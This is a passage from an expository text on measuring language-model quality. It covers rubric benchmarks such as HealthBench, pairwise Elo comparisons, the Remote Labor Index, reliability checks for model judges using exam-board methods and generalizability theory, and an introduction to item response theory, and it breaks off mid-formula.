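HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark with a rubric for every item. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives the number of criteria as 48,562. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, which amounts to

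score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of the positive points available).

The benchmark's total score is the average over conversations, and an average below zero counts as zero. Suppose the chest-pain rubric also deducts 6 points for advising the user to take a friend's heart pills. An answer that meets all three criteria but gives this advice scores (10 − 6)/10 = 40%, while a harmless answer that only asks about other symptoms scores 30%. An answer with dangerous advice can therefore outscore a harmless one unless the penalty outweighs the points it earns elsewhere.

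Averaging over conversations can hide failures too. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports a round of training that raised a medical model's total score from 50.3% to 60.1% on one version of HealthBench and from 22.2% to 33.2% on another. But among the answers that got worse, scores fell by 25 points on the first version and 51 on the second. Any group of worsened answers will show some drop, but the developers considered this one serious enough to undo the whole round.

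The latest version, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026. According to Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, it covers consultations, documentation and medical research, using conversations that physicians wrote. In September 2026, OpenAI reported these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
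| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

Astra's 63.4% is an average, so it doesn't show whether every answer earned about two-thirds of its points or some earned all their points and others earned none. The score also depends on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared one model's HealthBench scores under a new grader with OpenAI's published figures, and the two sets of scores differed by 6 to 12 points.

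### Correcting for length

A word limit, like the one in the law firm's test, stops models from gaining points just by writing more. HealthBench Professional uses a length penalty instead. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula as s − c(ℓ − 2000), where s is the score as a fraction, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer therefore loses 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

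The KMed-31B developers also applied the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with a larger penalty of 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. The adjusted scores and average lengths come from their report, and the unadjusted scores follow from the formula:

| | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 4,100 characters | about 41.7 | 25.3 |
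| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 characters | about 38.9 | 41.2 |

KMed-31B goes from slightly ahead to far behind, although neither model's answers have changed. Which model is better depends on how much weight brevity gets, and the definition of quality should include that weight.

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a competing medical system, objects to the straight-line penalty because a list of references makes an answer longer but helps a doctor check it, and because extra length may do less harm beyond a certain point. It suggests leaving references out of the count and asking clinicians how usefulness changes with length. It also notes that OpenAI uses its own benchmark to rank models it sells, and published only their total scores, without confidence intervals or the individual answers.

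### Choosing the better of two

Two markers can read an essay closely, agree on its merits, and still give it 14 and 17 out of 20. Comparative judgement avoids marks. Judges see two essays at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed a law of comparative judgement in 1927.

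For language models, evaluators mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength, β, and sets the chance that A's answer beats B's at

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

The odds that A wins are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, equals the difference in strength, β_A − β_B. If judges prefer A's answer 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in strength is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Leaderboards often convert this difference to the Elo scale from chess, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. A 60% win rate then corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 1.5 ≈ 70 points.

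With more than two models, software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Judges don't have to compare every pair of models. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula multiplies the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and predicts A will beat C about 69% of the time. This prediction can fail if judges value several qualities. They might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for accuracy, and C to A for tone, a cycle that no single scale can represent.

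The 70-point figure is also imprecise. If the 60% comes from 100 independent comparisons, its 95% margin of error is almost 10 percentage points either way, which corresponds to a range of about 3 to 144 Elo points.

Adding the same number to every β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no point on the scale marks where an answer becomes good enough. One legal summary could beat another 60% of the time whether both are excellent or both misstate the ruling. Teachers can get around this by including essays with known grades in the comparisons. If a new essay usually beats the C essays and loses to the B essays, its grade is probably between C and B.

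### What a preference rewards

Pairwise judges can respond to qualities that a rubric leaves out. AA-Briefcase combines the two methods into one Elo score. A rubric covers the facts, and judges choose which of two deliverables is "more thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported" and which is "more professionally presented", as Artificial Analysis puts it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the rubric results and Elo scores for five models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon meet almost the same share of the rubric's criteria (61.2% and 61.8%), but Opus 5.5 has 1,800 Elo points and Gemini has 1,611. On an ordinary Elo scale, this gap would mean that Opus 5.5 wins about three comparisons in four.

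The extra points may reflect better analysis, or length and polish. Neat slides, for example, can make weak figures look convincing. Evaluators can remove the formatting before judging. They can also add a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This length correction takes away too much credit if the extra length is content the reader needs.

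### Comparing with a professional's work

The remaining rule is to compare each answer with a professional's work, which serves as a fixed standard. OpenAI's GDPval does this for office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, in fields such as finance, law and healthcare, supplied tasks from their jobs that require a document, spreadsheet, set of slides or similar product. For each task, experts compare a model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be as good or better.

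GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% on GDPval in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs blind pairwise comparisons on the 220 public tasks and reports Elo scores. These scores can rank new models, but they don't show on their own how often a model's work matches a professional's.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from whole freelance projects. They collected 550 projects from 358 experienced freelancers, added a few from other sources, and removed many that were unsuitable. The remaining 240 include 3D product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the version that a paid professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project,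 and the median price was $200.

At first, Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the items on the list and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Their evaluators now look at the whole deliverable beside the professional's and choose one of three grades:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it, because it does not meet the brief as well as the professional's version or is of much lower quality.
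2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's version.

The main result, called the automation rate, is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. Evaluators also compare pairs of AI deliverables to produce an Elo score, with the professionals' score fixed at 1,000. A third measure is the total price of the projects that an agent completed. It can differ a lot from the automation rate, because an agent that completed every project priced at $200 or less would finish half of all projects but earn at most about a sixth of the money.

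When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra is about one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be noise.

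Some of the earlier rise came from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although on both tests the model succeeds by matching a professional. The kind of work is a likelier reason for the difference than the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. GDPval consists largely of the documents and spreadsheets that language models handle best, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require drawing,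 modelling or editing video. An acceptance rate therefore applies only to the mix of work in the test.

Acceptance also depends on the quality of the professional's version, since a model can match careless work more easily than careful work. An answer that comes close still counts as a failure. When asked to change the stone in a client's engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier models did, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked unprofessional, so it failed too. The pairwise Elo score can reflect this kind of progress.

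Checking a deliverable properly takes skill, which makes the method expensive. For a project that called for a floor plan and pictures of a new bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator. Only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was misshapen and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its evaluators and found that it ranked the models almost correctly. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so it was less reliable for deciding whether a client would accept the work.

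### What correct solutions still reveal

Human evaluation of this kind is too expensive for most benchmarks. A cheaper possibility is to examine transcripts from tests that models have already saturated, because they record how each model reached its correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether these transcripts can predict how well a model will do on harder items.

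The researchers recreated saturation using past models and benchmarks:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. To study the models of one half-year (the targets), they used seven or eight models from the half-year before as references.
2. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it.
3. They drew up to 100 saturated items, from easy to hard, and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer.
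4. They measured each model's ability on the remaining items with item response theory. The prediction methods had access to these measurements for the reference models but not for the targets.

The main experiment used 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and four domains: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Every transcript was correct, so the targets could not be ranked by score alone. The baseline prediction for each target was therefore the average ability of the reference models.

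In pairwise judging, a language model read two correct transcripts for the same item and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. In absolute scoring, the judge read one transcript at a time and rated the ability of the model that wrote it from 1 to 10. The researchers also tried predicting ability from countable features, such as length, expressions of doubt and the number of tool calls, and from embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers.

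| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 |
| Countable features | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

The squared error of pairwise judging was about a fifth of the baseline's. In units of ability, pairwise judging typically missed by about 0.5 and the baseline by about 1.2. Pairwise judging was also the only method that clearly beat the baseline in a test that accounted for how stable its predictions were.

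To turn the judge's choices into abilities, the researchers first compared the reference models with one another to find k, the amount by which the log-odds of winning rose with each unit of ability. The reference models' known abilities also provide the fixed points that the Bradley–Terry scale lacks. Suppose a new model wins 30 of 40 comparisons against a reference model with an ability of 0.5. Adding one to both the wins and the losses, to keep the odds finite, gives log-odds of ln(31/11) ≈ 1.04. If k is 0.8, the new model's ability is about 0.5 + 1.04/0.8 = 1.8. The final prediction combines such estimates across benchmarks and reference models.

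A physics question from the study shows why comparing answers can work better than rating them separately. Two models correctly gave the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model relied on a standard result, while the stronger one derived it in an answer three times as long. The absolute judge gave both answers a 6, but the pairwise judge chose the stronger model's answer whichever came first. However, the longer answer gave a sum as 1 when it should have been 2, and the judge missed the mistake every time. It favored the stronger model's answer for including a derivation, without checking that the derivation was correct.

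Length can't explain the overall result, because the predictions from countable features, which included length, did much worse. The useful information was often in the models' reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error of pairwise judging roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Most companies don't show outsiders their models' full reasoning, which limits the method. But pairwise judging with all reasoning hidden still beat the baseline for all six commercial models the researchers tested on coding.

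The method was much less dependable in mathematics and science. Among individual domains, its advantage was statistically clear only in coding (0.14 against 2.14) and cybersecurity (0.26 against 1.39). The researchers also repeated the experiment for mathematics and science in each half-year since early 2024. In four of these ten cases, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline.

The method did worst on the first reasoning models in the study, in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others. An evaluator relying on the method to warn of dangerous abilities would have been falsely reassured just as models improved sharply.

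The baseline is also easy to beat when models are improving, because it assumes that new models are no better than the previous ones. A judge can beat it just by rating the new models higher as a group. In coding in late 2025, the targets' abilities had a variance of about 0.62, based on the study's overall estimates, and the judge's error was 0.17, so it must have distinguished strong models from weak ones. In early 2026 the targets were much closer together, and their variance and the judge's error were both about 0.11. Assigning every model the group's true average would have done about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a judge can detect large differences in ability from transcripts than that it can rank leading models that are close in ability.

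A "correct" mark leaves out information about the model, but the study doesn't show how much it leaves out about the quality of the answer. The researchers asked the judge which model was more capable and checked its choices against results on harder items. They did not ask people which solution was clearer, more complete or safer to rely on. The law firm would need to ask its own lawyers those questions, because a judge that favours long derivations may well pick the summary that a lawyer finds harder to use.

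## Checking the reliability of graders

If the law firm gives the same summary to two lawyers, one may award it 6 out of 10 and the other 8. A model judge, a language model that grades other models' work, may also award it 6 on one run and 8 on the next. Exam boards face the same problem with essays, and they deal with it by checking their markers and correcting the scores rather than relying on a good rubric.

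### How exam boards control markers

New markers study the rubric and practise on essays that senior examiners have already marked. They also get anchor papers, sample essays that show what each score looks like. A marker who can't decide between a 3 and a 4 compares the essay with the anchors for both. During marking, examiners slip more pre-marked essays into the pile to see whether anyone has become stricter or more lenient.

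For important exams, two people mark each essay independently, and a third often settles large differences. The GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school, traditionally used two markers per essay to reduce errors by individual markers, as Song, Lee and Jiao note in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025).

Exam boards can also correct for severity. Suppose two markers grade the same 50 essays, and one averages 14 points while the other averages 11. The board can add three points to the stricter marker's other scores. With many markers, statisticians use the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives as

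log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k.

P_k is the chance that a marker awards score k, θ is the pupil's ability, δ is the difficulty of the essay question, λ is the marker's severity and τ_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. Once software has estimated λ for each marker, it can work out what an average marker would have awarded. The model assumes that all markers are equally consistent, an assumption that *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes as unrealistic. Subtracting a marker's average severity does not correct erratic marks.

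### Which controls work for model judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied these checks to 12 model judges. They scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and most of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American pupils. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human marks on average, and the harshest scored 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation mainly reflects whether two graders rank the essays in the same order, and it stays the same if a judge takes 200 points off every essay.

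All the judges had the same rubric, but this did not make their severity as consistent as training makes people's. On the American essays, the average scores of two trained markers differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, but the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers' when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations.

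Anchor papers help to correct this. When Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average severity from 100 human-marked essays and corrected for it, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Using only ten anchor essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which no fixed adjustment can remove. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The human marks came from online practice platforms and contain errors, so these percentages are approximate.

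Pre-marked essays also help detect drift. A human marker may become stricter when tired, and a model judge can change overnight when its developer updates it. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, which could be mistaken for a sharp fall in pupils' writing ability. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of five such changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

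Double scoring carries over less well to model judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel gave about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer on those items. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and that errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). A second judge should therefore come from a different developer.

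Graders may also let their overall impression affect every sub-score, which examiners call the halo effect. An essay with elegant sentences might get too many points for its argument. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that model judges do this more than trained people do. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

### Generalizability theory

These checks measure one source of error at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates several sources together and shows which is worth spending money to reduce.

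The analyst first chooses the *object of measurement*, which is what the analyst wants to distinguish using the scores. For the law firm, this could be individual summaries or the models that wrote them. *Facets* are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the items, judges, prompts and runs. The analyst then divides the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, into *variance components*, one for each source of variation.

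Suppose judge A gives two summaries 4 and 2 points, and judge B gives them 3 and 1. B is stricter, but both judges prefer the first summary. If B had given them 1 and 3, the judges would disagree about which summary is better. Statisticians call this kind of disagreement an interaction between summaries and judges.

For a ranking, only the interactions and random noise count as error, provided that the same judges grade everything. The generalizability coefficient is

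σ²p / (σ²p + σ²δ),

where σ²p is the variance due to real differences between the objects and σ²δ is the variance of the errors that can change their order. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often ask for at least 0.8. For an absolute decision, such as whether a summary scores high enough to send to a client, severity matters as well. The analyst adds it to the error term, and the result, called the dependability coefficient, is usually lower.

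### A worked design

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in which 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models each grade every message five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, producing 7,200 scores. Kishore simulated all the data, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real graders.

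| Source of variation | Variance | Counts as error for |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between messages | 1.089 | neither |
| Models disagree about which messages are better | 0.154 | ranking and absolute decisions |
| Prompt wordings disagree about which messages are better | 0.052 | ranking and absolute decisions |
| Disagreement specific to a model and wording together | 0.072 | ranking and absolute decisions |
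| Differences between runs, and other noise | 0.108 | ranking and absolute decisions |
| Severity of models and wordings | 0.139 | absolute decisions only |

With one call per message, the ranking error is 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) ≈ 0.74. Adding severity brings it down to 0.67. Averaging over several models, wordings or runs divides the components they affect by the number averaged, so the analyst can compare designs before paying for them:

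| Design | Calls per message | Ranking | Absolute decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 model, 1 run | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 wording, 1 model, 5 runs | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 wordings, 1 model, 1 run | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 wordings, 2 models, 1 run | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 wordings, 3 models, 1 run | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Repeating the same call five times helps least, because it reduces only the run-to-run noise of 0.108. An evaluator who checked only repeat runs would have found a consistency of about 0.93 and might have thought one model and one wording were enough.

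The coefficient also depends on whether the scores are meant to generalize to other judges. If the evaluator will only ever use these three models, their disagreements no longer count as error, and the ranking coefficient of the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores then show only how this panel rates a message, and other capable judges might rate it differently.

Kishore also built a fault into the data by making the models reward longer messages. The scores from the 12-call design still passed the usual checks. Their correlation with the human average was 0.88, and their mean was almost the same. The fault appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each message. An extra 9.5 words added 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Because all the models had this bias, the analysis counted part of its effect as real differences between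 messages.

Song and colleagues applied the same theory to real essays that 30 American students of Chinese wrote for four tasks. With two graders and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for trained people and 0.71 for models. Their study also shows that agreement between graders can overstate reliability. On email tasks, two model graders marking the same task correlated at 0.65 on average. But the coefficient for a single grader and a single task was only 0.29, because it also accounts for differences between tasks. The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, so current ones may do better.

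### When the object is a model

A judge can be good at ranking answers but poor at telling models apart, which a benchmark has to do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two popular collections of everyday requests, differences between the systems accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

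Anand's most useful result concerns tests with one judge. More items average out the error that comes from the choice of questions, but not a judge's tendency to favour particular systems. Even with an unlimited number of items, reliability can't exceed

σ²s / (σ²s + σ²sj),

where σ²s is the variance between systems and σ²sj is the variance due to judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60 for the full panel, which included a deliberately weak judge, and just under 0.80 for the six current ones. Reaching 0.8 with 30 items took five of the current judges, and no number of items would have been enough for one.

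The limit almost disappeared, rising to 0.986, when judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, although this part of the study had only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators should show every pair in both orders.

Error bars that ignore the choice of judge and prompt are also misleading. Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that they become less trustworthy as the amount of data grows. The interval narrows around the result from one judge with one prompt, which may be some way from the value the evaluator wants.

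### Repeating the same judgment

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how consistently a judge grades the same answers. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded two good answers, one by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, choosing the one it rated better each time, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, so a preference for the first answer may explain some of these differences. A majority of 11 choices matched the verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output, cut the rate of disagreement to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But rewording the instructions changed the preferred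 answer in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges preferred the same answer on only 22 of the 29 questions.

Yagubyan attributes 55.3% of the variance in the scores to differences between questions (signal) and 44.7% to noise within them, so a single score has a reliability of about 0.55. If the noise is independent from call to call, averaging five calls divides its variance by five and raises the reliability to 0.553/(0.553 + 0.447/5) ≈ 0.86. The true gain may be smaller. Each judge taken separately was more reliable than 0.55 (0.58 and 0.77), so the 44.7% probably includes some lasting differences between the judges or the answers, which repetition doesn't remove.

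Even 0.86 would not show that the judge can tell two good models apart, because the signal being measured is how much scores vary between questions. A judge that gave every answer to an easy question 10 points and every answer to a hard question 6 would have perfectly repeatable scores, but every model would get the same average. In Yagubyan's data, the average gap between the scores of the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers.

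Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the calls share. If a judge adds a point to every long answer, the average of five calls includes the whole point. Sunkavalli found that most judges needed only one call to give consistent scores. In the same study, though, on three of four sets of American essays, a second trained marker's score was closer to the first marker's than even the best judge's average over three calls was.

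### Three misleading coefficients

Evaluators would like to measure a judge's reliability without repeating calls or collecting correct grades. Classical test theory, the older statistical approach to test scores, has several coefficients that seem to allow this. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on 210 short science answers. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of the ten checklist points was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which points each answer contained.

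KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, measures whether the items in a test go together. For K checklist points it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²),

where p is the share of answers that contain a given point, and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others too. Nothing in the formula refers to the judge. With one judge and one prompt, there is no second set of verdicts to compare, so the judge's mistakes are mixed in with real differences between the answers. If all the answers were equally good, KR-20 would be near zero even for a perfect judge.

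In Zhu's data, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. An evaluator could therefore make the same judge look useless or fairly reliable just by choosing different answers for it to grade.

The second error is to read the dependability index Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark, as the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. The index also lies between 0 and 1, but it is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. The third error concerns Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates the probability that a decision would match the one based on a much larger pool of possible checklist points. That may be useful to a test developer, but someone checking a judge wants to know whether the judge applied these ten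 points correctly.

With a pass mark of five points, the results were:

| | Haiku | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The perfect judge does worse than Haiku on both coefficients. Haiku's 0.93 is somewhat inflated because it leaves out 30 answers whose verdicts the software couldn't read. Counting those as errors lowers it to about 0.80.

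Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, and reporting how often the judge accepts a missing point and how often it rejects one that is there. Haiku accepted missing points 10.4% of the time and rejected points that were there 0.1% of the time, so it was too lenient. Evaluators who don't have correct verdicts can vary the wording of the instructions, although Zhu's simulations suggest that three wordings give only a rough estimate.

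### Varying the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had already taken this approach in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They gave seven judges each grading prompt in its original form, with typing errors, with extra line breaks and with synonyms. They then used item response theory to separate the quality of each answer from the effect of the wording. For each judge and criterion, they calculated how much the precision of the scores changes with the wording (C_V, which should be at most 0.10) and the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error (ρ, which should be at least 0.7).

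No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but not for coherence, where its C_V was 0.29. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. When judges rated images, ρ was high (0.80 to 0.96), but their scores barely correlated with human ratings. A judge can therefore be consistent while measuring something other than the quality people care about.

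Choi and colleagues read a low ρ as evidence that the model isn't capable of judging. Zhu objects that ρ, like KR-20, also depends on how much the graded answers differ. Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges had a low ρ (0.34 to 0.53) when rating whether replies in a conversation were understandable, which suggests a problem with the replies or the two-point scale. When GPT-4o rated how natural the replies sounded, switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised its ρ from 0.57 to 0.95, so the lower figure can't have shown that the model was incapable of judging. The study is therefore better evidence about which prompts and scales work than about which models are fit to judge.

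### Grading a stronger model

Evaluators of the strongest models often can't assume that the grader knows more than the model. A weaker grader may still be useful, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one, as with a crossword solution. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that how well a model performs a task may affect how well it can judge that task.

Grader errors are most dangerous when stronger models make subtler mistakes. Suppose two models each give 80 correct answers and 20 faulty ones. The judge accepts all the correct answers, but catches 18 of the weaker model's crude mistakes and only 4 of the stronger model's subtle ones. It scores them 82 and 96, although they are equally accurate. A judge can also underrate a model by rejecting correct reasoning that it can't follow. In the study of saturated benchmarks, judges from late 2024 badly underestimated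 the first reasoning models.

An answer key helps a weak judge, but doesn't make it grade as well as an expert. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded papers that language models wrote in the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave every paper a higher score than the human examiners did and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they found.

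Evaluators can test a judge by planting known mistakes in strong answers and counting how many it misses. The mistakes should be as subtle as the ones the stronger model makes. Where possible, part of the grading should use checks that don't depend on the judge's understanding, such as running a program or checking a proof in Lean. Adding more judges of the same strength helps little if they all miss the same mistakes.

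### When experts disagree

Human experts make mistakes, so a model judge that agrees with them more closely is not necessarily more accurate, as *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out. If experts grade 10% of answers wrongly, a judge that is always right agrees with them on 90% of answers, while one that repeats all their mistakes agrees on 100%. This weakens the usual defence of a model judge, which is that it agrees with experts.

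When experts disagree, the result also depends on how the evaluator combines their opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges approved of models' answers 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter of two clinicians. The difference between the judges and the most lenient human grader was less clear.

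Comparing a judge with the experts' average can make the judge look better than any individual expert. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts correlated with one another at only 0.158 on average, while the judge correlated with their average at 0.715. These figures are not comparable, because averaging removes much of the experts' individual noise. Based on the 0.158 figure, a typical expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still does better than that, but it only approximates an average opinion that few of the experts may hold.

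A fairer test holds out one expert and compares both the judge and that expert with the rest of the panel. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) runs this test separately on items where people agree and items where they don't. On three benchmarks of software tasks, such as describing what a piece of code does, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person overall. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better than those judges.

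If the judge does as well as the held-out expert, it can probably stand in for one member of that panel on similar work. But its performance doesn't show which expert is right when they disagree. Suppose one of the law firm's lawyers gives a summary a low grade because it leaves out an exception, and another gives it a high grade because it is short. The firm has to decide which quality it wants and rewrite the rubric, because a judge that matches the average of the two grades would satisfy neither lawyer.

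## Estimating ability from answers to individual questions

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions each model answers correctly. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates each model's ability and the error of that estimate, and it can compare models that answered different questions.

### The two-parameter model

Ability has no upper limit, but the chance of a correct answer, P, can't exceed 1. The two-parameter model gets around this by working with log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. It assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with ability θ:

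ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

Solving for P gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of solving the item. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Between θ = −1 and θ = 1, with b = 0, a model's chance rises from 18% to 82% if a = 1.5, but only from 38% to 62% if a = 0.5.

Software first estimates a and b for every item from the answers of many models, a step called calibration. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the average ability of these models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. For a new model, the software keeps a and b fixed and looks for the θ that makes the model's right and wrong answers most probable. At that θ,

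Σ a·u = Σ a·P,

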